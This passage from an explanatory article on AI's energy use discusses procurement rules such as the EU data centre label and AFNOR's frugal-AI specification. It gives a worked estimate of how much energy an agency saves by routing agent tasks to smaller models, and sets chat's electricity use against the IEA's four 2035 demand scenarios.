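Linklaters expects public buyers to use the EU's data centre label when choosing suppliers, and lenders to use it in defining green finance. That would favour efficient buildings, but a supplier could run an oversized model in an A-rated data centre and still win the contract. Germany's 2023 act goes a little further by requiring data centre operators to tell business customers each year how much energy those customers used directly. In 2024 the French standards body AFNOR published a voluntary specification on "frugal AI", which gives buyers a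 method for assessing an AI service's environmental impact that they can refer to in tenders.

The choice of model matters most where staff use agents. In a hypothetical agency, 10,000 employees each send 20 ordinary questions a day, 250 working days a year. At 0.3 Wh each, the questions use 15 megawatt-hours a year. If 1,000 of the employees also run ten agent tasks a day, at the 100 Wh per task that Hannah Ritchie assumes, those tasks use 250 megawatt-hours a year. Moving half of the tasks to a model that needs a sixth of the energy would save about 104 megawatt-hours, about seven times what banning all chat would save.

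It would be more practical for a contract to require that routine tasks go to the cheapest model that passes the buyer's own quality test than to name a particular small model, which would soon be out of date. The contract could also ask for energy figures that include idle machines and cooling, as Google's did. Until buyers have those figures, they can use price as a rough substitute.

Purchasing rules have the same weakness as personal restraint. While chips are scarce, when one agency uses less, the supplier can sell the freed capacity to someone else. But a large buyer has more influence than an individual, because a supplier that builds energy reporting or better routing for one big contract can offer it to all its customers at little extra cost.

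### How these savings compare with the IEA's four cases

The IEA's forecasts show how large a change it would take to noticeably alter total energy demand. The agency models a Base Case, a High Efficiency Case, a slower-growing Headwinds Case and a Lift-Off Case, in which people adopt AI faster and the industry overcomes shortages of chips and grid connections.

The cases are fairly close together in 2030, but the differences are large by 2035. In the IEA's 2026 report, the Lift-Off Case is closer to the Base Case in the near term because of equipment shortages, and the two lower cases separate later than the agency expected in 2025. The table uses rounded figures from the agency's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*. According to the 2026 report, the two lower cases are largely unchanged since then.

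| | Electricity use in 2035 (TWh) | Difference from Base Case (TWh) | Difference as a multiple of all text chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off Case | 1,700 | +500 | about 140 |
| Base Case | 1,200 | – | – |
| High Efficiency Case | 970 | −230 | about 60 |
| Headwinds Case | 700 | −500 | about 140 |
| All the world's text chat, at 1 Wh per query | 3.65 | – | 1 |

If chat grew tenfold by 2035 without getting any more efficient, it would use 36.5 TWh, about 16% of the difference between the Base and High Efficiency Cases. Chat's current use, 3.65 TWh, is less than the increase in the Base Case projection for 2030, from 945 TWh in the 2025 report to around 950 TWh a year later.

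The High Efficiency Case uses about a fifth less electricity than the Base Case, a far smaller saving than the 8- to 20-fold gains that Oviedo and colleagues describe. This is mainly because the Base Case already includes rapid improvement in chips, software and models. Only further gains lower the projection, so a company that adopts better software at the expected rate does not reduce it.

The real saving could also be smaller than 230 TWh. The High Efficiency Case holds demand fixed, although cheaper AI would attract some extra use. It also assumes a possible shift towards running models on phones and laptops instead of in data centres. That shift would lower data centres' consumption, but the devices would use electricity for the same work, without the savings from batching.
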